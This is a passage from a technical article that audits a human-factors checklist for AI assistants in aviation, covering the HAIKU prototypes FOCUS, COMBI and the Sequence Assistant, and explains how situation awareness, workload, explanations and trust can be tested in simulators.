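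### Auditing the published answers

Kirwan's article gives 17 answers with their justifications. Fourteen are plain yeses, two are mixed, one is "to be decided", and none is a plain no. Because the justifications are included, readers can check the answers against them, and several do not match.

The trust item is the clearest example of one verdict covering two different answers. It covers both whether the human trusts the AI without over-trusting it and whether anyone teaches the human to recognise malfunction or bad judgement. The verdict is yes. Kirwan explains in the justification that the pilots and controllers did not over-trust the assistants, because they knew these were prototypes, but that they had not been taught to recognise aberrant behaviour. The answer to the second question is therefore no.

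The evidence on over-trust is also weak, because people who are wary of a system because it is a prototype may be much less wary once their employer has installed an approved version.

Another question is whether "at least some operational explainability" is possible, and Kirwan answers yes. FOCUS displays its explanations on the electronic flight bag, a separate screen to the captain's left, but pilots had little time for explanations in the two simulations. In a different answer, Kirwan notes that pilots did not use the supporting displays on that screen because of the emergency. He also answers yes to whether pilots can see how the AI represents the situation, and cites the same screen as evidence. For FOCUS, two of the fourteen yes answers therefore depend on a screen that pilots had little chance to read when they needed help.

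The workload answer is easier to defend because it follows the question's wording. The question is whether workload lets the human stay proactive instead of reactive, "except for short periods". Kirwan acknowledges that a startled pilot is reacting, but he answers yes because the period is short. However, FOCUS is used only during that short period, so the exception covers all of its use and the answer was almost bound to be yes. It would be more useful to ask whether startled pilots have less to cope with when FOCUS is on than when it is off.

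The evidence on workload for the Sequence Assistant is that controllers thought it might help most when workload increases. Their expectation doesn't establish how hard they were working.

Kirwan answers yes to the question about detecting AI errors because participants noticed when something was incorrect. The cause was usually a mistake in the system's database. But this doesn't show how many errors they missed. Reviewers need a count of all the errors that occurred, and the most reliable way to get one is for the test team to put errors into the simulation on purpose (seeded faults).

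One verdict is more cautious than it needs to be. Kirwan marks "to be decided" beside the question of whether the level of autonomy changes dynamically and who determines this, but his justification already contains much of the answer. FOCUS starts when it detects startle, the pilot can switch it on or off at any time, and the controller can switch the Sequence Assistant on and off. Not all the errors favour the prototypes, which suggests that the form is more at fault than the reviewers.

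### Why the verdicts go wrong

Many of the questions are compound. The item on trust needs at least three answers, because a person can trust an AI too little, trust it too much, or lack the training to tell when it is failing. Another item is about whether users' opinions inform the design as part of a team with expertise in data science, safety, security, human factors and operations. The answer is yes, although Kirwan notes that security was outside HAIKU's scope. A single yes to a question with so many parts will usually mean that most of them are met, but not all.

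The article also gives one verdict for three quite different systems. Kirwan's question about whether the human can modify the AI's parameters gets the verdict "N/TBD". According to the justification, COMBI's crew can change its priorities, while the FOCUS pilot and the tower controller cannot change anything. A separate verdict for COMBI would have been yes.

The answers may have been pooled because the article's scope grew. According to the January 2025 preprint of *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, the illustration would use one cockpit prototype, while the version published in April covered three systems. A table with one verdict column works well enough for one prototype, but with three systems the reader has to work out which answers apply to which system.

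Reviewing the systems separately would not solve every problem. A review of the Sequence Assistant alone still produced a "yes" about arrows that some participants missed.

Some answers describe what a system should do eventually. For example, Kirwan answers yes to the question of whether the AI can detect human errors and either notify the person or correct them. He justifies this by saying that FOCUS is "intended" to detect reduced performance after startle, and that the other two systems have the "potential" to help with errors. These are reasonable hopes for prototypes, but a reviewer assessing what the current version can do should enter "to be decided".

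A yes is not always good news, because some questions only collect facts. Kirwan asks whether there are any new or suppressed roles, and answers yes for the FOCUS concept, which removes one of the two pilots from the cockpit, and no for COMBI and the Sequence Assistant. If someone reported that the prototypes met 14 of 17 requirements, or 82%, the loss of a pilot would count as a requirement met. Questions that collect facts should have a separate column or no verdict.

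Finally, the records are sometimes imprecise about who supplied the evidence. In the 2024 review, Kirwan and colleagues report that "pilots" liked several aspects of the Sequence Assistant, a tool for controllers. This is probably a slip, but it would matter to an outside reviewer trying to trace the claim. A short note such as "four controllers, first simulation, debrief notes" would identify the source.

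### Two items rewritten

The items on explainability and trust are easier to answer when each question covers one thing and each system gets its own verdict. The answers below use only evidence from the published HAIKU reviews.

| Rewritten question | FOCUS | COMBI | Sequence Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system give its reasons in terms the operator can use? | Yes, in a summary on the electronic flight bag | Yes, with icons and a further layer of detail | Yes, in a single line |
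| Do operators have time to use the explanation during the task? | No, in a sudden emergency | To be decided | To be decided |
| Do operators follow the advice when it is right? | To be decided | To be decided | To be decided |
| Do operators reject the advice when it is wrong? | To be decided | To be decided | To be decided |
| Do operators receive training in how to recognise AI malfunction? | No | No | No |

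The review replaced the two printed yeses with three yeses, four noes and eight items to be decided. The prototypes have not changed, but the designers can now see where they need evidence.

For COMBI, the team could probably answer yes to the question about time fairly quickly, since the crew have minutes to spare and Kirwan reports that the explanation helps when they don't know the airports. The team would need to record how often crews opened the explanation and whether they finished reading it. The Sequence Assistant needs a closer look because Kirwan considers its single line sufficient, but the 2024 review noted that users found some levels of explanation unclear.

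A "no" answer does not always require a redesign. A pilot trying to recover control mainly needs to know where to look, and can wait for the reasons until the aircraft is stable. The FOCUS team could therefore accept the lack of explanations for a lightning strike and record why. Kirwan points out that explanations might matter more in a less clear-cut event, such as an electronics failure, so the team should test such an event before accepting the gap more widely.

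The full entry on training for the Sequence Assistant might look like this:

> No. The controllers used the prototype without being taught how it can fail. The training lead will prepare three recorded examples of wrong sequences and show them to every participant before the next simulation. This answer should be reopened after the debrief.

A "no" to a question about training is acceptable at this stage of design, because most training comes later. Recording the answer helps ensure that the training isn't forgotten.

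Splitting questions makes the checklist longer, and few teams would want to turn 165 items into 500. A team can split only the questions where a wrong answer could contribute to an accident or where the justification contains a "but". It can leave the others whole and give each the verdict that fits its weakest part.

### Would another team give the same answers?

Even a well-written question leaves room for judgement. Two reviewers may agree that some participants missed the arrows but disagree about whether the display is good enough.

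People who evaluate the same interface with the same method find different problems, which usability researchers call the evaluator effect. *The Evaluator Effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2001) reviewed 11 studies of three common methods. For each pair of evaluators, it divided the number of problems both had found by the number at least one had found. Average agreement ranged from 5% to 65% across the studies.

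In an earlier experiment, published in 1998, Jacobsen, Hertzum and Bonnie John had four evaluators separately analyse the same videotapes of people using a computer program. The evaluators found 93 problems between them, but only 20% appeared on all four evaluators' lists, and 46% appeared on just one. When each evaluator picked the ten most severe problems, none appeared in all four selections.

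These evaluators had few prompts to guide their search for problems. A checklist directs everyone to the same subjects, so reviewers using Kirwan's questions might agree more often. They might also agree less on the verdicts, because words such as "sufficient", "timely" and "meaningful" can be interpreted differently. HAIKU's published results cannot be used to test this because they contain only one independent set of answers for each prototype. Another team might also have found 27 issues in FOCUS, but not necessarily the same ones.

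Reviewing as a group helps, but it does not produce independent answers. A junior controller may not want to argue once the design owner has said that the alert is clear. As a precaution, two or three reviewers can answer the same 20 or 30 important questions alone before the meeting. The team can then spend its time on the questions where their answers differ, and keep the original answers on file. If reviewers often disagree about an item, its wording probably needs work.

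### Does the review improve designs?

The main evidence that the review helps is that participants liked it. Kirwan reports that the design teams found it straightforward and useful, "and even provocative". This matters because busy engineers will not keep using a method that wastes their time. The reviews also recorded issues that the designers took seriously enough to pursue.

This evidence is still fairly weak. Kirwan wrote the requirements and also reported how well they worked, and the teams that judged them belonged to the same project. He describes no comparison with a team that used a different checklist or no checklist. He also doesn't report whether the changes led to fewer errors, faster recovery or any other safety benefit.

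It is also hard to tell which improvements came from the checklist, because the teams were running simulations and hazard analyses during the same period. In the first FOCUS evaluation, five professional pilots tried the assistant in an A320 simulator in two startling scenarios (Duchevet, Dong-Bach and colleagues, *FOCUS*, 2024). Kirwan counts spoken guidance among the refinements from his review, but he also mentions the idea alongside feedback from the first simulation, so the designers might well have added it without the checklist.

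COMBI's development raises the same difficulty. Dos Reis and colleagues were already drawing requirements from EASA's objectives, using STPA (a hazard analysis that examines how unsafe control actions can arise), and simulating different divisions of work between the crew and the assistant. Any of these could have exposed a problem with roles before the checklist review did.

Later work has not filled the gap. Stroeve and colleagues call their use of the Sequence Assistant a first step towards empirical validation, and say the insights remain qualitative because this kind of AI is still in research and development.

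Kirwan calls the checklist provisional and its use in HAIKU a preliminary step, so he doesn't claim that it is a proven safety method. He judged it by whether project teams could use the questions to find new insights and improvements that convinced them, and he reports that they could. The review is also short, taking about a day for each prototype, or one to five days for each type of analysis in the fuller procedure. The questions are sensible enough that a team can justify spending a day on them without a controlled trial.

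That is a good answer to the complaint about the missing comparison group. It is a weaker defence of the verdicts, because designers using a design aid rely on its answers to decide what to work on next, and an incorrect "yes" can lead them to overlook a real problem.

A project could get better evidence without a large study. Before the review, the team would list every issue it already knew about from simulations and hazard analysis. Afterwards, it would count only the new issues and check how many caused trouble for operators in the next simulation. FOCUS went through two rounds of simulation, with five pilots in the first and twelve in the second, so its designers may already have most of the records needed.

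## Testing situation awareness and workload

Kirwan asks whether the interface keeps the person and the AI "on the same page", and whether workload leaves the person proactive instead of reactive. He answers yes to both for all three HAIKU prototypes, based largely on what pilots and controllers told the design teams. For example, pilots felt that FOCUS helped them regain situation awareness faster after a startle. Such opinions are worth collecting, but people can feel well informed when they have missed something important, and a simulation can test whether they have.

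### What would justify a "yes"

To share situation awareness with an AI system, an operator has to know the state of the traffic or aircraft and the state of the AI, and to notice when the AI's data no longer match the real situation. The National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022) describes what awareness of an AI system could include: its status, goals and current tasks, the validity of its data, its confidence, and what it will do next.

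People and AI systems also get their information from different sources, so their pictures of the situation can easily differ. A tower controller might know about a flying-school aircraft that has no electronic strip, while the Sequence Assistant computes an order that leaves it out.

The two checklist items are easier to answer as five questions:

| Question | Evidence that would justify a "yes" |
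|---|---|
| Does the operator know the state of the traffic or aircraft? | Correct answers during a simulation, at least as often as without the AI |
| Does the operator know the state of the AI? | Correct answers about its data, its pending actions and its next step |
| Does the operator notice when the AI's picture is wrong? | The share of deliberate mismatches that operators notice in time |
| Can the operator plan ahead in normal operation? | Workload ratings taken throughout the session, in light and heavy traffic |
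| Can the operator cope just after the AI fails? | Workload and performance for that period alone |

Kirwan's article includes a separate item on situation awareness in emergencies but does not answer it. This item may be the most important one for FOCUS.

### SAGAT, step by step

The best-known test of awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the late 1980s. The experimenter stops a simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks the operator what is going on. Experimenters could use the same method to test the Sequence Assistant.

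1. **Derive the information needs.** An analyst asks experienced controllers what their goals are, which decisions each goal involves, and what they need to know to make each decision. To decide whether the KLM flight can depart, they need to know how far away the British Airways flight is, how fast it is approaching and whether the KLM flight is ready. They also need to know whether the assistant is about to change the order.

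2. **Write the questions.** These should cover the three levels of awareness that Endsley calls perception, comprehension and projection. "Which arrival is faster than expected?" tests perception, "Is the gap long enough for the KLM departure?" tests comprehension, and "Which aircraft will use the runway after that?" tests projection. Kirwan describes SAGAT as covering the past, present and future, but a team that followed this literally would spend a third of its questions on history.

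3. **Decide what counts as correct.** The team might accept a distance within one nautical mile of the true figure. It should agree on such margins before seeing any answers.

4. **Choose the stopping times at random.** Controllers who can predict a freeze will memorise the screen just before it. Endsley advises against stopping in the first few minutes, before people have built up a picture of the traffic.

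5. **Freeze the simulation and blank every display.** The controller answers quickly, from memory and without talking to anyone. In a test of COMBI, the two pilots should answer separately, because it doesn't help the captain if only the first officer knows that the nearest airport has closed.

6. **Score the answers against the true state.** The simulator's records supply the facts about the traffic, and the assistant's log supplies the facts about the AI. Experts may have to work out the right answers to questions about the future, since the controller's later actions can change what happens.

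7. **Resume, and compare conditions.** The same controllers should also handle similar traffic without the assistant. A score of 80% means little until the team knows what controllers score today.

SAGAT's main advantage is that operators don't have to judge their own awareness. Critics usually object that it interrupts the task and tests memory. In Endsley's own experiments with fighter pilots, published in 1995, short freezes did not measurably change performance, and the pilots could still report what they knew several minutes into a freeze. But a tower controller who can't recall an aircraft's speed may know where to find it, which is often enough.

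In Francis Durso's Situation Present Assessment Method, the experimenter asks the operator questions while the simulation runs and the displays stay visible, and records how long the operator takes to answer. The method suits controllers who rely on the screen, but the questions add to their workload and may draw their attention to something they had overlooked.

Neither method is suitable for the first seconds after a lightning strike, because freezing the simulation would give a startled pilot a rest and asking a question would add another interruption. A FOCUS team could freeze the simulation once, after the pilot has regained control, and rely on recordings of the pilot's gaze and actions for the period before that.

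### Self-ratings and behaviour

Self-ratings are much cheaper. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate their understanding of the situation, the demands on their attention and the attention they had available. The score is understanding minus the difference between demand and supply:

SA = U − (D − S)

An operator who felt they understood everything and had attention to spare will score highly on SART even if they missed an aircraft, because people can't rate their awareness of something they never noticed. SART is therefore better at showing whether a display feels confusing than whether the operator understands the situation correctly.

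Researchers nevertheless rely heavily on this kind of evidence. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) found that studies most often measure human-AI interaction through users' perceptions, trust and attitudes.

Behaviour is more objective evidence. The team can record how long a controller takes to notice that an arrival is too fast, or whether a pilot corrects a falling speed before it reaches a limit. These results matter directly for safety, but they don't always show what the person knew. A controller may do the right thing out of habit, or because the AI prompted it.

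Eye tracking can mislead reviewers in a similar way. FOCUS computes a "situation awareness score" for each flight parameter. The score drops while the pilot isn't looking at the parameter, at a rate that depends on the parameter's importance and how fast it is changing. When the score falls below a threshold, FOCUS highlights the parameter, first as a caution and then as a warning. The score is a sensible way to decide when to prompt a pilot, but it measures where the pilot has looked. People can look at an instrument without taking in what it shows, so a high score shouldn't count as proof of awareness.

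Objective tests of situation awareness are worth the trouble. The National Academies cite a review by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance, in military operations, aviation and other fields. That figure counts only the studies that found a link and doesn't show how strong the link was. Some researchers doubt that situation awareness is a scientific construct, but even if they are right, a controller who doesn't know that a landing will come first has a problem.

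### Measuring workload

The most common workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the operator rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high number is bad on all six.

In the original NASA-TLX, the operator also chooses, from each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the one that contributed more to workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times the operator chose it. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. Many teams skip the weights and average the six ratings, a version called "raw TLX". The two versions can give different scores, so a report should name the version used.

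NASA-TLX works well for comparing two designs on the same task. Its weakness is that one form, filled in at the end of a 40-minute session, covers both the quiet half-hour and the two difficult minutes.

Instantaneous Self-Assessment is a crude way to measure workload during a task, but it shows when the peaks occur. (The scale shares the acronym ISA with the Sequence Assistant.) Every few minutes, a controller presses one of five buttons, from 1 (under-used) through 3 (comfortable) to 5 (excessive). If the controller is too busy to press a button, the team should report the missing rating as a possible sign of overload, not just leave it out of the average.

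Overload is easier to spot than underload because people start to drop tasks, rush checks and stop planning. A controller with little to do may stop following the traffic closely and then need time to understand the situation when something goes wrong. Kirwan warns in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* that low awareness, a sudden jump in workload and an AI that can't explain itself "could well be a recipe for disaster".

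Time saved is a poor measure of situation awareness or workload. Kirwan gives COMBI a "very clear" yes on workload because it saves the crew at least ten minutes and spares the first officer considerable work. That is probably right, but the crew would still have to check COMBI's proposed airports during an already difficult flight. A fair test would compare the whole diversion, including the checking, with and without COMBI.

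### An invented example

Suppose eight controllers try the Sequence Assistant in a 30-minute simulation, and the assistant stops working at the start of minute 21. The team collects a workload rating every minute, because a longer interval could miss the peak. It has agreed in advance that the average should not exceed 3.5 and that no more than one controller should choose 5 in any minute. The figures are made up.

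| Part of the session | Average workload (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Minutes 1–10: light traffic, assistant on | 1.5 |
| Minutes 11–20: heavier traffic, assistant on | 3.3 |
| Minute 21: assistant stops | 4.6 |
| Minutes 22–23: controllers rebuild the sequence | 4.0 |
| Minutes 24–30: controllers work without it | 3.0 |
| Whole session | 2.7 |

The overall average of 2.7 passes easily, but the design fails the other limit because five of the eight controllers chose 5 in minute 21. The average alone would not have shown this failure.

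A workload rating of 1.5 in the first ten minutes may just mean that traffic was light, so the team should compare it with a rating for the same traffic without the assistant. If controllers working without the assistant rate their workload at 2.5 and notice a late go-around sooner, the assistant may be leaving them with too little to do.

The team measures awareness in a separate session because pausing the simulation just after the failure would spoil the workload ratings. It pauses the simulation twice and asks eight questions each time, which gives 16 answers to each question.

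| Question | Correct answers out of 16 |
|---|---|
| **Traffic** | |
| Which aircraft will use the runway next? | 16 |
| Which arrival is faster than expected? | 15 |
| Which two arrivals are closest together? | 14 |
| Which departure will no longer fit? | 13 |
| **The assistant** | |
| Is it working normally, working with missing data, or off? | 9 |
| Which flight did it move last? | 8 |
| Which change, if any, is waiting to take effect? | 5 |
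| What will it do next if you do nothing? | 4 |

The controllers answered 91% of the traffic questions correctly but only 41% of the questions about the assistant. A combined score of 66% would hide both results. Some of the correct answers may be guesses, especially on the question with three options.

The result in the last row is the most serious. Most controllers didn't know what the assistant was about to do, so their silence could hardly have been consent.

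The team should therefore enter "yes" for awareness of traffic, and "no" for both awareness of the AI's state and workload after a failure. The designers could add a countdown to each pending change and, when the assistant stops, keep the last valid sequence on the screen, clearly marked as out of date. The team would then repeat both sessions with new traffic, because the controllers would remember the old scenarios.

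### What the FOCUS simulations measured

The first FOCUS evaluation tested the design with five pilots, too few for statistical analysis. All five were men. Four were qualified on the A320 and one on Boeing aircraft, and their experience varied greatly. Each had about 20 minutes of training with the simulator and the assistant before flying alone.

All five pilots flew a final approach in which lightning struck the aircraft and disconnected the automation. Time ran short in some sessions, so only three flew the other scenario, in which loose cargo shifted just after take-off and pitched the nose up. An experimenter triggered the assistant, FOCUS, by hand because the team had not yet built the startle detector. The trial therefore couldn't show how pilots would cope if FOCUS missed a startle or reacted to one that hadn't happened.

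The team recorded heart activity, skin conductance, muscle activity and facial expressions, mainly to check that the events had the intended effect. The lightning did, with pilots rating their startle at 7.0 out of 10 on average and their surprise at 7.6. The cargo shift had a milder effect, with ratings of 3.7 for startle and 5 for surprise. The evidence on the assistant itself came from questionnaires and interviews. The team did not report SAGAT scores, a workload scale or a comparison with pilots flying without FOCUS.

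Pilots generally liked the highlighting and rated its usefulness 3.85 out of 5 on average. One said he had missed a change in speed until FOCUS highlighted it. Another thought he would have checked the right instruments anyway, but that the prompts saved him time.

The pilots were less convinced by the features of FOCUS meant to calm them, a slowly pulsing green light that set a breathing rhythm and a wristband that imitated a resting heartbeat. Some found it hard to think about their breathing while dealing with failed automation, and none noticed the wristband during the exercise. Overall, the pilots were unsure whether FOCUS limited the harmful effects of startle and surprise.

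Some pilots also found the highlighting overwhelming. Pilots who checked fewer instruments got more red boxes, so FOCUS added clutter for those who were already having the most trouble keeping up. The eye tracker also sometimes failed to register that a pilot had looked at the heading or the runway alignment, so those boxes stayed on. A workload measure might have shown how much the extra clutter mattered.

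Twelve pilots took part in the second round, which tested changes such as spoken prompts. Kirwan reports that FOCUS helped startled pilots regain awareness and control, but notes that the analysis of this round was unfinished. HAIKU's second validation report, which CORDIS lists among the project's results, should have the figures. The first round alone would justify answering "to be decided" for awareness and workload, with a note that pilots found the highlighting useful.

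In a stronger test, half the pilots would fly with FOCUS and half without it. The team could then compare how quickly each group looked at the vertical speed and brought the aircraft back within limits. This would require more pilots than having each one fly both ways, but separate groups are necessary because a second lightning strike won't startle someone who has just experienced the first.

Two of FOCUS's designers later contributed to *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (2025), which used machine learning to tell startle from surprise, a step towards the detector FOCUS lacked. The distinction matters because a surprised pilot may need help understanding the aircraft's behaviour more than help calming down. Accurate detection would make FOCUS start at the right time, but pilots could still find its help distracting.

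### What more automation does to awareness

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments to see what happens as automation takes over more of a task. They counted automation as greater when it did more at any one stage, or when it moved from gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions.

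| Outcome | Effect of more automation |
|---|---|
| Routine performance | Improved clearly |
| Workload while the automation worked | Fell, but less consistently |
| Situation awareness | Got worse |
| Performance after the automation failed | Got worse |

The losses were most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. People must keep thinking about the situation to choose an action themselves, but they can approve the automation's choice while knowing much less.

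On this reading, FOCUS stays on the safer side of the line as long as it only directs attention. COMBI crosses the line by recommending airports, although the crew still choose between them. The Sequence Assistant goes furthest because it selects a sequence and implements it. Its reviewers should expect good results in routine traffic but not treat them as evidence that a failure would be handled safely.

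The meta-analysis can't predict how large the loss will be for any of these prototypes. It covers only 18 experiments, from several fields, on automation that predates today's AI assistants. The pattern may also be weaker among professionals doing realistic work. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the same trade-off in nuclear process control and did not find it (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Experienced operators may be able to keep up with the process in ways that laboratory volunteers can't.

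The trade-off is therefore a good reason to test a design for awareness and failure performance before deciding whether to reject it. The team should measure both how long the person takes to regain control and their workload after the failure, since someone can take over quickly and still be overwhelmed.

### Newer simulator studies

Recent European projects have started to collect this kind of evidence. For the SafeTEAM project, Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025) designed simulator exercises in which several airline pilots worked with an assistant for stabilised approaches. An approach is stabilised when the aircraft has settled on the right speed and path early enough to land safely. These criteria make it a convenient test case because the team can compare what pilots report with how well they flew.

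The JARVIS project tested AIR-DA, a cockpit assistant for flights with one pilot at the controls. According to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, the researchers recorded the pilots' strategic decisions, looked at their workload and situation awareness, and then asked for their opinions. The researchers were still evaluating the data when the article was written. Using both decisions and ratings is better than relying on either alone, since a pilot may report a light workload and still choose a poor airport.

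CODA, a project for air traffic controllers, predicts the controller's mental state and uses the prediction to adapt the automation. It reports improvements in workload, stress and fatigue from small-scale simulations, but the only evidence it reports on situation awareness is positive feedback from the controllers. The work took the concept from technology readiness level (TRL) 1 to TRL 2, so the results are a reason to continue development. The team will need objective tests of awareness at later stages.

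These studies test a wider range of assistants, but they don't yet show how much AI support improves situation awareness or what happens to awareness when the support fails. A reviewer evaluating the Sequence Assistant would still need results from tests of that system.

### Pass marks, sample sizes and short sessions

Neither SAGAT nor NASA-TLX has a general pass mark. A TLX score of 50 could be fine during a busy approach but worrying during a quiet cruise. Pechlivanis, Ziakkas and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Single Pilot Operations Era*, want regulators to require workload validation before airlines fly with one pilot, but they don't propose a pass mark.

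They say earlier reductions in crew size succeeded partly because the industry demonstrated "workload neutrality", meaning that the remaining crew did not have to work harder. A team could apply the same idea to an assistant by requiring that workload and awareness be no worse than in today's operation, with a stricter limit for the minutes after a failure. It should also set a separate minimum score for awareness of any fact that could prevent an accident. Ninety per cent accuracy may be acceptable for recalling an aircraft's speed, but not for knowing whether the runway is occupied.

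Small samples make even a perfect result uncertain. If 45% of pilots would fail to recover safely, there would still be about a 5% chance that all five pilots in a trial would succeed (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). With twelve pilots, the corresponding failure rate is 22%. A team would need 59 successes in a row to rule out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence, assuming the pilots are typical of those who will use the system. Five pilots can still reveal a serious design problem, as the red boxes showed.

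Short sessions can bias the results in either direction. Pilots with 20 minutes of training may find an assistant harder work than they would after a month. They also know they are in an experiment and that something will probably go wrong, so they are likely to be more alert than on a routine flight. The loss of awareness that worries human factors specialists may only develop after hundreds of uneventful flights. Kirwan suggests simulations that last for months, which would be expensive. A cheaper alternative is to bring the same pilots or controllers back several times over a few months, let most sessions pass without incident, and not tell them which one will include the failure.

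## Testing explanations and trust

A controller may know that the Sequence Assistant is about to move a flight without knowing why or whether to allow it. Designers add explanations to help with that decision. All three HAIKU prototypes received a "yes" on the checklist for offering "at least some operational explainability", but this shows only that the explanations exist. Operators may not understand them, or may understand them and still follow bad advice.

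### What an explanation question can ask

One of the thirteen explainability requirements in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* is that the explanation has several levels, covering the AI's goals, "reasoning" and data sources, so that the user can judge the advice and decide how far to trust it. A designer who has built the levels could fairly say the requirement is met without knowing whether pilots can use them to judge the advice. It is better to ask separately whether the levels exist, whether they help users judge the advice, and whether they help users decide how far to trust it, because each question needs different evidence.

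| Question | How to test it | Example for COMBI |
|---|---|---|
| Does an explanation exist? | Inspect the display and compare it with the data the AI used | The crew can see which factors counted most |
| Does the operator understand it? | Change one input and ask what the AI would now recommend | "Would this airport still be on the list if you had half a tonne less fuel?" |
| Does it improve decisions? | Compare decisions with and without it, for right and wrong advice | How often crews reject an airport whose runway is too short |

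A desk review can confirm that an explanation exists, but reviewers should also check that it matches what the AI did. Designers often explain a neural network by using a second method to estimate afterwards which inputs mattered, and that estimate can be wrong. They can avoid this problem by choosing a model whose rules people can read. *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* compares neural networks with learning classifier systems, which learn if-then rules, for choosing an airport in an emergency. The models learned from professional pilots' answers to an online survey, which the researchers expanded into 7,140 labelled scenarios. A faithful explanation of a model trained this way shows why other pilots would probably prefer an airport, so the crew still have to check that the airport is suitable today.

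Reviewers can test understanding by asking users to predict what the system will do. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023), a literature review, cites a definition of interpretability as users' ability to "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". For example, a pilot who understands why COMBI left out the nearest airport should be able to predict what would put it back on the list. Saying that the explanation was clear doesn't show this understanding. The team should check the predictions against what COMBI does when someone changes the input, and allow for guessing, since 60% correct on yes-or-no questions is not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

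A chart of the network's most influential inputs may help developers and investigators, whose needs EASA treats separately from those of controllers. But the designers should not offer the chart as proof that a controller can understand the advice.

### Matching the explanation to the time available

A crew using COMBI can usually spare a minute to read an explanation. COMBI shows its proposed airports on a moving map and as icons, and the crew can open another layer to see which factors it ranked highest. The Sequence Assistant shows the controller a single line of text, such as a note that an arrival is coming in too fast.

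At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a controller can read an eight-word line in two seconds and a 120-word explanation in thirty. The new sequence might take effect before the controller finished the longer explanation, and reading it would add to a busy controller's workload. The single line is therefore a sensible choice, provided the controller can check it with a glance at the radar. That may not always be possible, because the Sequence Assistant looks further ahead than controllers do today, and the reason for a change may involve an aircraft the controller isn't watching yet. In that case, the line should identify the aircraft.

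According to CORDIS, HAIKU's designers used construal level theory to plan the explanations for all six of the project's assistants. The theory holds that people think about distant events in broad terms, such as goals, and about immediate events in concrete detail. On this view, a crew an hour from landing might want to know that an airport would protect passengers' connections, while a controller with an aircraft on final approach needs to know the aircraft's speed and spacing. The project had tested the tower assistant's explanations by February 2024, but CORDIS gives no figures. Venditti and colleagues returned to the theory in a 2025 conference paper on explanation interfaces, listed by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence.

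The theory is a reasonable guide to how much detail to offer, but the task determines what that detail should cover. Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz, at the German Aerospace Center, list criteria that pilots apply when they compare alternate airports, including distance, fuel on arrival and stopping margin (the runway left over after the aircraft has stopped). An explanation built on these criteria would give the crew numbers they can check, such as a stopping margin of 300 metres, which is much easier to verify than a suitability score of 87%.

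In a master's thesis on a pilot advisory system from the same centre, Ternus (2024) found that more detailed explanations made no significant difference to perceived trustworthiness, except for whether the information seemed sufficient. The JARVIS project studied how much information about an AI builds trust, using simulations with 21 commercial pilots in September and October 2025. CORDIS lists no results yet.

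### What the COMBI trials found

COMBI's designers began by showing a mock-up to six airline pilots, as *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* (Hentati, Letouze and colleagues, 2024) reports. The mock-up presented a flight from Marseille to Munich in four kinds of weather. The pilots chose COMBI's top priority: passenger comfort, airline profitability or "pilot cognitive comfort", which concerns how much mental effort a route demands. The display then scored each route on all three and showed safety as a grey bar fixed at 100%, because the pilot could not trade safety away.

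Each pilot tried three versions while thinking aloud.

| Version | What it proposed | What the pilots did or preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, decision support | Three routes that best served the pilot's first priority | Rated it most useful; took longer to decide |
| 2A, cooperation | One route for minor threats; otherwise the same as 1B | Rated it least useful; decided quickly |
| 2B, collaboration | Two routes that balanced the priorities in different ways | Rated it between the others; took longer to decide |

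The researchers had expected decisions to improve with each step from 1B to 2B, but the pilots liked 1B best. They scored all three versions above 5 out of 10 for usefulness. (The later prototype, with its list of up to three airports, resembles the version that its own designers labelled 1B, which adds to the doubt about its 2A/2B rating.)

Hentati and colleagues suggest that pilots may have accepted the single route, even if it wasn't the best one, because they had nothing to compare it with. If so, a fast decision could be a warning sign. A reviewer who saw only the decision times might have chosen 2A.

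In the interviews, pilots readily understood passenger comfort and profitability but had trouble with cognitive comfort, so they could not fully judge a score based on it. The grey safety bar should have a separate question because a pilot could read its "100%" as a measurement. The bar reflects a rule that every proposed route must be safe, and it would presumably still show 100% if COMBI had the wrong runway length in its database.

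The pilots' average trust was 2.75 out of 5 and did not change after they used the mock-up. The paper calls this level "average" in one place and good in another. The questionnaire measured general tendency to trust technology, which a short session with a mock-up was unlikely to change. With only six pilots, the researchers sensibly reported trends without statistical tests.

Twelve pilots took part in the later COMBI simulations. Kirwan reports that the touchscreen suited the task, but he gives no figures on how often the crews opened the explanation layer, whether it led them to choose better airports, or how often they accepted a poor suggestion. These figures may be in HAIKU's second validation report or in its report on communication between people and AI, which CORDIS also lists.

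On the published evidence, the answer for COMBI is "yes" on whether it gives an explanation, and "to be decided" on whether pilots understand it and whether it leads to better decisions. The designers were still training COMBI to fit pilots' expertise and preferences. That should make its advice more welcome, but it complicates the test, because a pilot may accept an airport only because they would have picked a similar one anyway.

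### What controllers accept

Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn tested this effect with 16 controllers in *Strategic Conformance* (2016). They recorded how the controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft, then showed them solutions disguised as advice from automation. Some solutions were the controller's own, and others came from a colleague who had solved the problem differently. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, but still rejected about a quarter of them.

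Given that result, reviewers should interpret acceptance rates carefully, because controllers may reject advice without finding a fault in it, or accept it just because its style is familiar. All the solutions were workable, so the experiment could not show whether controllers would catch a dangerous one.

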